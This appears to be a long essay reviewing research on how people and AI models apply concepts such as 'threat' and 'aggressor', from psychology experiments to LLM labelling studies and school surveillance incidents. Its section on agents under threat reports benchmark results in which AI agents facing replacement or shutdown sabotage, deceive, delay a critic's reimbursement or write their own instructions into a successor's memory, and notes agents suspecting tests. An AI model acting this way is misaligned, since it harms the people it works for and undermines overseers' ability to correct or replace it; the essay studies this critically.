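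Removing feedback does not always make people see more targets. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical experts looked for abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells grew rarer, but without it their judgments hardly changed. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, found only a weak shift in the opposite direction without feedback, too small to distinguish from chance. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that people's categories expand less when there is a clearer standard for the right answer. No laboratory test can settle whether a face is threatening in the way a biopsy can settle whether a lesion is cancer.

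To tell people whether they had judged a dot's color correctly, the experimenters first had to decide where purple ends and blue begins. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ and c for their faces because "Is this face threatening?" has no objectively correct answer. Feedback could steady a guard's threshold, but somebody would first have to decide which people are threats. The feedback would also have gaps, since a guard that turns a visitor away never learns whether the visitor would have attacked.

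A machine trained on people's labels would not necessarily reproduce the way their labelling changes. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on labelled examples in which one category became rare. The network shifted in the opposite direction from Levari's students, recognising every member of the common category but only 61 per cent of the rare one. A network trained to minimise errors can reduce them by favouring the common answer.

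### Two studies that found no expansion

In 2022 Devine and others reported that young women became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight after seeing a larger number of thin ones. Clearer Thinking's Transparent Replications project repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women instead of 419. The coefficient for the shift was 0.53, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 1.43, compared with 3.85 in the original study.

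The replicators advise against treating this as strong evidence that the effect doesn't exist. The bodies that people found most ambiguous were heavier than the original researchers had expected, so the group shown more thin bodies saw few ambiguous ones. The calculation that recommended about 200 participants also relied on faulty assumptions. These problems explain why a smaller study might miss the effect, but they explain less well why the same design gave such different estimates, since the original confidence interval, from 3.10 to 4.61, does not overlap with the new one.

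*Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence of anger* (McDonagh and Sweeny, 2025) is closer to the subject of threats. It reports three experiments in which 90, 91 and 147 students saw one face or a crowd of four for a tenth of a second and said whether the expression was happy or angry. Angry faces appeared in 75 per cent of trials in some blocks and 25 per cent in others. The students tended towards seeing anger, especially in crowds and in faint expressions, but changing how common anger was had no overall effect on this bias. Telling them the true percentages, or false ones, made no difference either. In the first experiment the bias was stronger when anger was common, but only for students who saw that block first.

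This partly challenges the finding about threatening faces, but the experiments differed. Angry faces never made up less than a quarter of the trials, whereas Levari's threatening faces fell to 6 per cent, and the students chose between two emotions instead of deciding whether one label applied. "Angry" also describes a person's expression, while "threat" adds a judgement about danger. People's concept of anger may be more stable than their concept of threat, but establishing that would require testing both words on the same faces.

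### Whether the chairman meant it

A changing threshold is harder to manage if it depends on moral judgements as well as on what people have seen recently. Joshua Knobe found that moral judgements can change people's answers to an apparently factual question. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

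Of the 78 people in this experiment, some read about the harm and others about the help. Among those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the help said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who orders his men up a hill without caring that this will move them into the line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. This time, 77 per cent said that the harm was intentional, and 30 per cent said that the help was.

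Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, reproduced the result when it tested the chairman's story on almost 8,000 people from many countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how intentionally he had acted at an average of 5.34 when he caused harm and 2.17 when he helped. Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen found a similar asymmetry in preschool children.

However, Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat reported in 2017 that the effect varied widely across eight cultures. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu it was reversed, and people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional. Follow-up experiments suggested that the reversal had to do with how people saw the chairman's status. A machine trained on American answers would therefore misjudge what some Samoans mean by "on purpose", or at least how they apply the phrase.

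Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal test, the chairman does not intend the effect on the environment in either story, because he would start the programme even if that effect were certain to happen anyway. Likewise, the rival firm that cuts its prices does not intend the company's bankruptcy. If people judge the firm as they judge the chairman, whether they say it ruined the company intentionally may depend on whether they think the ruin was wrong.

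### Is the moral judgement part of the concept?

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several explanations, and they have different implications for a machine.

Knobe and Dean Pettit argued in 2009 that people compare an agent's attitude with a default. We call coffee cold at room temperature, but not beer, because we expect coffee to be hotter. We expect people to oppose harming the environment, so a chairman who doesn't care either way seems comparatively willing to harm it. We also expect people to favour helping it, so the same chairman seems comparatively reluctant to help. On this account, "intentionally" may keep the same meaning while the threshold for applying it varies from case to case. But the threshold depends on what people ought to care about, so a designer could not set it once and leave morality out.

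Others think the answers are mistakes. Mark Alicke, Bertram Malle and Sarah Nelson have studied how the wish to blame someone can distort judgements of what that person did or meant. If blame explains the answers about the chairman, a developer should correct the labels before training a machine on them. In Knobe's counterexample, a businessman in Nazi Germany reorganizes his company for profit, knowing that this will break a racial identification law. People tend to say he broke the law intentionally. In a version where the change complies with the law, they tend not to say he obeyed it intentionally. Few of them could have wanted to blame him for breaking such a law. The case also suggests that a norm can affect these judgements even when the speaker doesn't accept it.

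Edouard Machery suggested an explanation that doesn't involve morality. He proposed that people see a harm as a cost the agent accepts for a benefit, and that they call accepted costs intentional. In his example, Joe wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version its price has gone up by a dollar, and in the other it comes in a free commemorative cup. Joe doesn't care about the extra dollar or the cup, but 95 per cent of people said he paid the dollar intentionally, while only 45 per cent said he got the cup intentionally. A machine could learn to recognise costs and benefits without learning to condemn anyone, but what counts as a cost still depends on someone's values.

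Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo argued in 2010 that norms are simply good evidence about minds. Someone who breaks a norm must have been willing to act despite a reason not to, while someone who follows it could have had many different motives. If so, the machine needs information about which norms people hold, just as predicting traffic requires the rules of the road, but it doesn't need to establish whether those norms are right.

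Knobe's experiment alone cannot show which of these accounts is right. Changing the outcome's moral quality changes people's answers, but this effect might reflect the content of the concept, the threshold for applying it, a bias, or an inference about the chairman's mind. Experiments like the one with Joe and his smoothie help because they vary cost and morality separately.

### Who caused the problem

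Norms also affect judgements of causation, which matters because every main theory of self-defence requires some causal contribution to a harm. Knobe and Ben Fraser described a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one pen. Later the receptionist has none left for an important message, which would not have happened if either of them had left a pen. On a scale from −3 to 3, people agreed that the professor had caused the problem (an average of 2.2) and disagreed that the assistant had (−1.2).

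Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe set out a theory of such cases in *Cause and Norm* (2009). When people look for a cause, they imagine how things might have gone differently, and they more readily imagine an abnormal event replaced by a normal one. They find it easier to think "if only the professor had left the pens alone" than to think the same of the assistant. An event can be abnormal because it is statistically unusual, breaks a moral rule or departs from how something is supposed to function. Hitchcock and Knobe think this tendency is useful, because people usually want to know what to change next time.

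Blame doesn't seem necessary for people to single something out as a cause. In one example, a machine short-circuits if two wires touch the battery at once, and only one of them is supposed to touch it. People select the misplaced wire as the cause, though nobody blames a wire. In another, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug that a pharmacist has also approved, and the patient recovers. People are more inclined to say that the doctor caused the recovery than that the pharmacist did, though the recovery is nothing to blame the doctor for.

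Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann offered a rival explanation in 2016. They argued that "Who caused the problem?" is ambiguous, because it can mean "Whose action contributed to it?" or "Who is accountable for it?" Their five experiments suggested that people often answer the second question. For instance, people's answers depended on whether the person who broke the rule knew about the rule. This explanation fits the case of the professor better than that of the wire, so more than one explanation may be correct.

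If they are right about the professor, a developer could improve the labels by asking about contribution and accountability separately. Under Hitchcock and Knobe's theory, this would help less, because norms determine which alternatives people compare with what happened. Richens and colleagues also had to choose a default for comparison when they measured harm. People seem to choose the default based on what is normal or right, usually without noticing. For example, the journalist's report and the system's own misconduct both contribute to the system's shutdown, but someone who thinks the report should never have appeared will probably call the report the cause.

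### Babies, helpers and hinderers

Adults have spent years absorbing other people's norms. If infants who cannot yet talk distinguished attackers from victims, that would be better evidence that any human learner finds this distinction early.

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported a similar result in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. An experimenter then offered both characters to each baby. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies had no preference when the climber was an object without eyes that did not move by itself, so the babies did not simply like things that push upwards. In further tests, babies preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to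 a hinderer.

This design avoids the threshold problem because a baby's choice between two characters shows a ranking, regardless of how bad a character must be before the baby would call it bad. But it is hard to know what the ranking is based on. Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber bounced happily after reaching the top but not after being pushed down. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in their version did not point up the hill, so babies may not have understood what it wanted.

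Later studies produced mixed results. Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined them in a 2018 meta-analysis and estimated that about two thirds of infants choose the kinder character. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) then ran a much larger, preregistered test for the ManyBabies project. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the version with a climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, and in the version with an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

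With roughly 300 infants in the climber's version, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which rules out both the original study's 93 per cent and an average of two thirds in this set-up. The laboratories showed films so that every baby saw the same events, whereas the original babies watched a live puppet show, which may hold a baby's attention better. The preference could also emerge later than researchers thought. But the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that infants under eleven months prefer helpers.

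Even a strong preference for helpers over hinderers would not amount to a concept of an aggressor, because people can hinder others without being aggressors. A householder who holds her door shut against a burglar is hindering him, as the computational model of hindering also implies. Other infant studies have come closer to separating aggression from hindering. In 2011 Hamlin and colleagues reported that eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that treated a badly behaved puppet harshly, while five-month-olds preferred a puppet that was kind, whoever it was kind to. In 2017 Yasuhiro Kanakogi and colleagues reported that six-month-olds preferred a shape that stepped in to protect another from an attacker over one that did not. These infants appeared to respond to defence as well as help, but the samples were small, and ManyBabies tested only the hill scenario.

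## Experiments on AI models

Large language models are trained on more discussion of attackers and victims than a person could read in a lifetime, while infants under a year old have heard very little. Models therefore provide a better test of whether a system can learn "threat" and "aggressor" from how people use the words. Some researchers ask models to label incidents. A model that does this well may still act badly, and other researchers record what a model does when it has the chance to act against somebody.

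### Labelling attacks and self-defence

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) sorts reports of political violence into six categories, including battles between armed groups and violence against civilians. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested six models on 1,000 of these events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. The four small general-purpose models chose ACLED's category for 62 to 79 per cent of the events. When they confused battles with attacks on civilians, they mostly labelled battles as attacks. Google's Gemma 3 4B labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles as attacks on civilians, but none of 362 actual attacks as battles.

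The other two models had been trained on 81,104 ACLED records from Africa. They agreed with ACLED on 94 to 97 per cent of the events and showed no bias towards accusation. So a system can learn to tell a fight from an attack if people have labelled thousands of examples using one set of rules. ACLED's distinction depends largely on whether both sides were armed, which is easier to judge than who was in the right.

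Muki and Owolabi also report that every model classified state forces' actions as attacks on civilians less often than other groups' actions. In Nigeria the gap was 31 percentage points for one of the specially trained models. They call this bias, but that model made only 28 errors in 1,000 events. With 500 events in each group, those errors could account for at most 5.6 points, so most of the gap must already be in ACLED's labels. The evidence of bias is better for Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, which correctly identified attacks on Nigerian civilians 22.5 points less often when the state was responsible.

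Self-defence is harder to recognise, because a text can describe a killing accurately but leave out what justifies it. For *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) collected 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions from South Korean courts and gave models the facts as the prosecution had stated them. In 431 of the acquittals, the court had found the act justified, for example by self-defence or the victim's consent. The small Chinese model Qwen-2.5-7B classified 86 per cent of those defendants as guilty, although its instructions told it to consider such justifications in a separate step.

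When Jeong and Lee had the same model also argue for the defence at each step, the figure fell to 17 per cent. In one case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards attacked the defendant with a knife. After someone took the knife away, the defendant knelt on the man's neck for about ten minutes until the police came, and the man died. The model first decided that the danger had ended when the man lost the knife. Arguing for the defence, it pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and it then changed its verdict. The facts were the same both times, and the dispute was about how long the attack had lasted.

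The lawyer also raised the share of guilty defendants whom the model acquitted from 10 to 31 per cent. In assault cases, the model typically accepted a claim of self-defence in a fight that both sides had joined. But the model also became much better at telling guilty from innocent defendants, not just more willing to acquit. Over all the cases, the sensitivity measure d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.5. The prosecution's text had contained useful evidence that the model did not use until something prompted it to. A guard that gets information only from the person who called for help would face a similar problem.

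Larger models had the same difficulty. GPT-4.1 mini convicted 60 per cent of the innocent defendants, and Gemini 2.5 Flash convicted 77 per cent. With the lawyer, these rates fell only to 58 and 62 per cent. Both models date from 2025, and today's best models are far stronger. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says he thinks leading models are now probably better at moral reasoning than the median person.

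### Where the labellers disagree

These scores measure agreement with labels that people assigned. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), three people labelled 30,000 posts and disagreed about only 676 (2.3 per cent). Disagreement would be low in any collection where most posts are plainly harmless. The labellers disagreed about implied threats, how likely a threat was to lead to harm, merely offensive remarks, and jokes. An adversary who wanted to threaten someone without triggering a guard would use these same kinds of post.

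The definition that labellers receive can matter more than who they are. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes the development of a system to review violent video. A model was first given a definition of "threat" that included giving orders, and it marked 715 lines of speech as threats, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. After the definition was limited to threats of violence, it marked 129.

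Berlin and Swanda (2026), of Cisco, tested much more precise definitions in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Three people and three leading models applied the company's definitions to 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the people failed to agree unanimously on 301 conversations per 1,000 and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. Some people flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the written rules exclude. Models given only a paragraph-length definition disagreed with one another on up to 66 real conversations per 1,000, while the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000 with the full text.

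Models can apply a long rulebook more consistently than people can, which is encouraging for a designer who has one. But writing the rulebook required value judgements, as did writing the 1933 list of aggressive acts. Staff at Cisco, for example, had to decide whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment.

Models without a rulebook agree with some people more than others. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. About half the people gave the reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less. They were more favourable to government and corporations, and closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues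 call these findings preliminary, and none of the questions was about self-defence. Still, self-defence law often depends on whether a defender's fear was reasonable, and a guard would have to judge that too.

Lazar reports a related tendency. He argues that training models to follow rules has made them too eager to have users obey rules as well, even absurd or unjust ones. A guard with both tendencies would probably side with the bailiff, but might do so even if the court order were corrupt.

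### Changing a name or a word

If two countries swap roles in an otherwise identical story, the verdict should swap with them. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime under international law against another. Seven models received each scenario twice, with only the countries' names exchanged. The models classified the act, rated its severity and argued for each side. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly they had treated the two versions.

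All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than pairs of fictional countries or countries with no recent conflict. Their average unevenness scores for the tense pairs ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. China and Taiwan produced the most uneven answers, at 5.33, and Ethiopia and Eritrea the least uneven, at 2.89. Some of this unevenness is ordinary inconsistency, because rewording only the opening sentence also changed the answers. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the effect of rewording for the tense pairs and 0.57 for the others. The model with the highest score, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the story's premise for only one of the two countries in 22 per cent of the tense pairs.

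Only five of the scenarios concern the crime of aggression. Each keeps the attacker and the victim in the same places in the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming one side first affects the verdict. Order can matter when a model compares two texts, which is why Abboud and colleagues had the judge read every pair of answers in both orders.

A single word can also change the label. When Muki and Owolabi inserted "unprovoked" into Nigerian reports, the models changed their answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for neutral edits. The label should have stayed the same, because provocation doesn't turn a battle between armed groups into an attack on civilians. Mack, by contrast, used "unprovoked" to sum up the whole exception for defence. The word had no reliable effect on reports from Cameroon. The largest change there, 67 per cent after adding "violating human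 rights", comes from only six trials.

A verdict should change, though, when the facts do. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, while older models such as GPT-3.5 judged both wrong. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most AI judges of safety kept their verdicts in a large majority of cases after receiving new context. They were more likely to change them when the case contained words that are rare in web text. A guard that rarely changed its verdicts might still treat the bailiff as a burglar after reading the court order.

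Some models have the opposite fault and react more strongly than people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a decision about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Emphasizing the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some models. This case resembles a defence exception, because the reason for acting against someone is to prevent harm.

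Recent models are steadier in other respects. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' quick answers with their answers after reasoning. Claude and Gemini changed their verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.5 in 6 per cent and Qwen3.5-397B in 9 per cent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts changed by small edits were mostly in cases where the model already gave varying answers to the same question. A designer could therefore find many of the fragile cases by asking a model each question several times, and send the ones where its answers vary to a person.

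Nobody seems to have repeated Levari's experiment on language models by making threats rarer and checking whether the model starts to flag milder ones. A model that judges each case in a new conversation has no earlier cases for comparison, so its threshold can't drift as the students' did, but a guard that keeps a running log could drift. Muki and Owolabi found that examples in the prompt can affect the balance of errors. With three worked examples, OLMo 2 7B's rate of mistaking Cameroonian battles for attacks on civilians was 1.6 percentage points higher than its rate of the reverse mistake. With five examples, the difference was 10.4 points.

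### Do different models share a concept?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that AI models become more alike internally as they become more capable, because they converge on the same statistical model of reality. If this were true for concepts like "aggressor", it would support the hope behind natural latents, that different learners divide the world into the same concepts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

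*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested the hypothesis more strictly. Some similarity scores rise with model size even without any real convergence, so the researchers compared each score with what chance would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity then largely disappeared, including on a common measure called CKA, but larger models still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours. For example, two models might both place "burglar" next to "robber" and disagree about how far either is from "bailiff". According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the hypothesis is that models reach the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from overlap between neighbours, which is one of the weaker kinds.

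Two other papers offer evidence on where the similarity comes from. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models, whose settings are random, were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the similarity may therefore come from a shared design, though CKA is one of the measures that model size can inflate. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. This suggests that the models had learned more about which words appear together in text than about what the words mean.

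Agreement between models about which inputs are near neighbours would help with clear cases. But the defence exception depends on borderline cases, and a score averaged over thousands of inputs is weak evidence of agreement on those. Models from different companies also train on much of the same web text, so they could agree because of that shared text rather than because each reached the same result independently.

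### Agents under threat

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as email. When an agent faced replacement, or its goals conflicted with its employer's, it sometimes acted against the people responsible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *AM-BENCH* that the study's three scenarios were contrived and put the agents under immediate time pressure. They also note that some models acted without any apparent understanding of the situation.

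Their own benchmark has 35 scenarios set in ordinary office work, in which agents learn the situation from emails and records. Each scenario contains a "perceived threat" to the agent's continued operation, present goals, reasoning ability, tools or resources, and an opportunity for misconduct, such as sabotage or deception. In one, an insurance company's agent called ARGUS reviews the expense claims of Dana Brooks, who has recommended shutting it down because of its false alarms. ARGUS can delay her reimbursement by marking her claims as suspicious. Like the journalist, Dana endangers the system by reporting its faults.

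Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario 25 times on ten models, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Another model judged whether the agent had misbehaved, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did.

| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 54.6 |
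| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The newer GPT and Claude models did much better than their predecessors, so agents don't inevitably respond to a threat with misconduct. The misconduct rates also include more than attacks on people. One run counted as misconduct because Grok assigned software bugs through an old interface that the company had told it to stop using, which hurt nobody in particular.

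This benchmark uses "threat" very broadly, to include a supplier dispute that delays an upgrade and a budget cut that removes a tool. The baseline is whatever the agent would otherwise have had, whether or not it was entitled to that. In one scenario file, the entry for "threat actor" names Lena Ortiz, the administrator who could keep the agent running. These categories suit a study of what puts pressure on agents, but a guard that used them to decide when to apply force would treat an accountant who cut the agent's budget as an attacker.

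### Mistaken for an aggressor, or merely in the way?

An agent might delay Dana's money because it mistakes her for an attacker, in which case its concept of an aggressor has failed. But if it delays the money only to avoid being shut down, and never classifies her at all, a better concept would not have protected her.

AM-Bench's judge checks whether the agent's written reasoning shows that the agent was aware of the threat and the opportunity, recognised that exploiting the opportunity would be inappropriate, and gave a reason for what it did. The judge doesn't directly check whether the agent saw anyone as an attacker.

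The runs without a threat offer the best clue to whether the models were defending themselves, since an agent that faces no threat cannot be doing so. GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved more often with only an opportunity than when it also faced a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 34.5 per cent of the opportunity-only runs. Adding a threat raised its rate by about 28 points, so a mistaken belief that it was under attack could explain at most part of its misconduct.

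The agents' stated reasons support the same conclusion. In the three examples of misconduct that Zhang and colleagues give from the software scenarios, no agent calls anyone an aggressor. Gemini 3.1 Pro, facing replacement, secretly wrote its own instructions into its successor's memory and said this would uphold its main directive. Gemini 3 Flash, which worded a code review to help it get an upgrade, appealed to an "operational requirement", and Grok cited efficiency.

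Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62 per cent of runs, and in 38 per cent it did so after reasoning that, according to the judge, met all four criteria, including recognition that the act would be inappropriate. An agent that believed it was justly defending itself would have little reason to consider the act inappropriate. But the judge seems to have applied this criterion too loosely. It found that Gemini 3 Flash had recognised that its code review was improper, although the printed excerpt shows no such recognition.

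I think the agents mostly acted without using the label. This fits Lazar's distinction between understanding reasons and being disposed to act on them. A more accurate classifier of aggressors would not have stopped the agents unless something also made them consult it before acting. Researchers could test the concept itself by adapting the method of Poli-Bias. They could show a model Dana's complaint twice, once about the model itself and once about another company's system, and ask each time whether she is an aggressor. If the answer changed, the concept would be at fault.

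### Suspicion of a test

AM-Bench hides the threats in routine messages so that the agents are less likely to suspect a test. A sample system prompt also includes the line "This is a live production environment." Gemini 3.1 Pro still reasoned that the replacement "might be a test of my primary directive", and then wrote to its successor's memory anyway.

Such suspicion could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks people are watching may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also behave worse because it assumes nothing is at stake, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked real systems that it took for simulations. Gemini may have thought that protecting its directive was the right answer to the test. The rates in the table don't separate these effects, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acted.

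Invented scenarios also affect labelling. Abboud and colleagues set theirs in the future so that they couldn't coincide with real events, and some models rejected them as untrue. When the researchers told the models to accept the premise, three of the seven treated the countries more evenly, so part of the apparent bias about attackers came from rejecting the scenarios as untrue.

The scenarios also leave out most of what a guard would do. AM-Bench gives an agent one threat at a time, in English, and the worst the agent can do is abuse office systems. None of its agents is allowed to use force against an aggressor, so none has a reason to apply the word "aggressor" too broadly. An agent allowed to use force in defence would have that reason, and it might justify misconduct by calling its target an aggressor.

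## Records of systems in use

Unlike the agents in AM-Bench, some software already in use can lead to armed police being sent. Reports of individual cases establish that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because correct alerts seldom make the news. They rarely settle why it happens, though a detailed report can help show whether the software got a fact wrong, the software applied a bad definition to correct facts, or people misused a correct label.

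### A bag of crisps

On a Monday evening in October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was chatting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had eaten some Doritos and pocketed the empty bag. Soon afterwards a group of police officers arrived, aimed their weapons at him and made him get down on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

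Omnilert's gun-detection system had flagged the bag as a possible firearm. The district has used the system since 2023 on footage from more than 7,000 cameras, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it. The company declined to release the image, so outsiders can't judge how much the bag looked like a gun.

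The software sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. after mistaking a bag of Doritos for a gun, and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. The principal, who didn't know about the cancellation, reported the alert at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23. Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* gives these times from district records. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that county officials then called for a review of why Allen was handcuffed after staff had found no weapon.

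The district and Omnilert both said that the system had worked as designed. That claim is defensible because the software was designed to flag possible guns for people to check. But eleven minutes after staff had cancelled the alert, the principal's report set off a response suited to a real gun. Either a better detector or a procedure that passed every cancellation on to whoever might call the police would have prevented the incident. The district chose to improve its procedures, with yearly retraining and clearer steps for alerts after school hours. An automated guard would also need a way to pass cancellations from the part that classifies people to the part that acts.

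Nobody disputed what counts as a gun when a detector mistook a bag of crisps for one. A gun detector does not have to identify aggressors, but whoever responds to its alert still has to tell an attacker from an off-duty police officer.

Missed attacks may have little to do with how "threat" is defined. Education Week (2026) describes a Dallas school where a student walked through metal detectors in April 2024 and shot a classmate in the thigh later that day. School police blamed human error. A year later another student shot and wounded four people there after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

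### Messages on school accounts

Thousands of American school districts also use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be false alarms. More than 200 of these, about a quarter, came from homework.

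That leaves roughly 400 alerts that staff did not dismiss, and officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The records don't show how many dangerous messages the software missed, so they can't be used to measure how well it distinguishes dangerous messages from harmless ones. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. That may have made the software better at distinguishing the two, or it may only have raised the threshold for an alert and let more real threats through. The companies keep their false-alert rates private, and Lawrence may not be typical of other districts.

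One arrest in Tennessee depended on what counts as a threat. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl was chatting with classmates through her school account. They teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

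The software identified the girl's words correctly, and they were a threat if that means any statement that someone will be killed. If a threat must be a sign that someone may actually attack, the rest of the conversation mattered too, and her mother said it showed that the girl was joking. A Tennessee law passed that year required schools to immediately tell the police about any threat of mass violence against a school, which left little time to ask whether a pupil meant it.

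Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blamed how the school had used the product. He said it is meant to catch early warning signs before a problem needs the police, and he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". He has an interest in defending the product, but he identifies a real difficulty. A broad definition of "threat" does little damage if the response is a talk with a counsellor. The school system kept the broad definition and made arrest the response. I think that combination is mostly to blame, though software that took account of the teasing might also have prevented her arrest.

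In Polk County, Florida, the person Gaggle flagged was often the person it was meant to protect. Officers there reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state law for people who may harm themselves or others. A lawyer for the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. A designer who let "threat" cover self-harm would need a separate rule for when a guard may override someone for her own good, because a defence exception does not cover that.

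### Writing about violence

A student can write about a killing without threatening anyone. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (Value the Markets), a reprint of a 2025 investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, describes a girl called into the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. In her district, in Vancouver, Washington, the monitoring software Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about a tenth of the enrolment. At her school, which specialises in the arts, it flagged about a quarter. The share may be higher there because students write more fiction, but the figures don't establish that.

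Some officials would not call her case a failure. A counsellor at another school in the district said alerts give her a chance to meet students she might not have met before. If that is the purpose, even a mistaken alert has some use. The student thought it was good that the school was being careful, but said it could be "a bit much".

Elsewhere, software flagged students for visiting web pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*, or publications about Martin Luther King Jr., according to public records cited by the Knight Institute. The trigger for each flag is unclear. If it was the violence in these texts, the software's definition of a threat failed to separate describing violence from threatening it. A program that accounted for a text's purpose could avoid many such errors, but it would still have difficulty recognizing a real threat written as a story.

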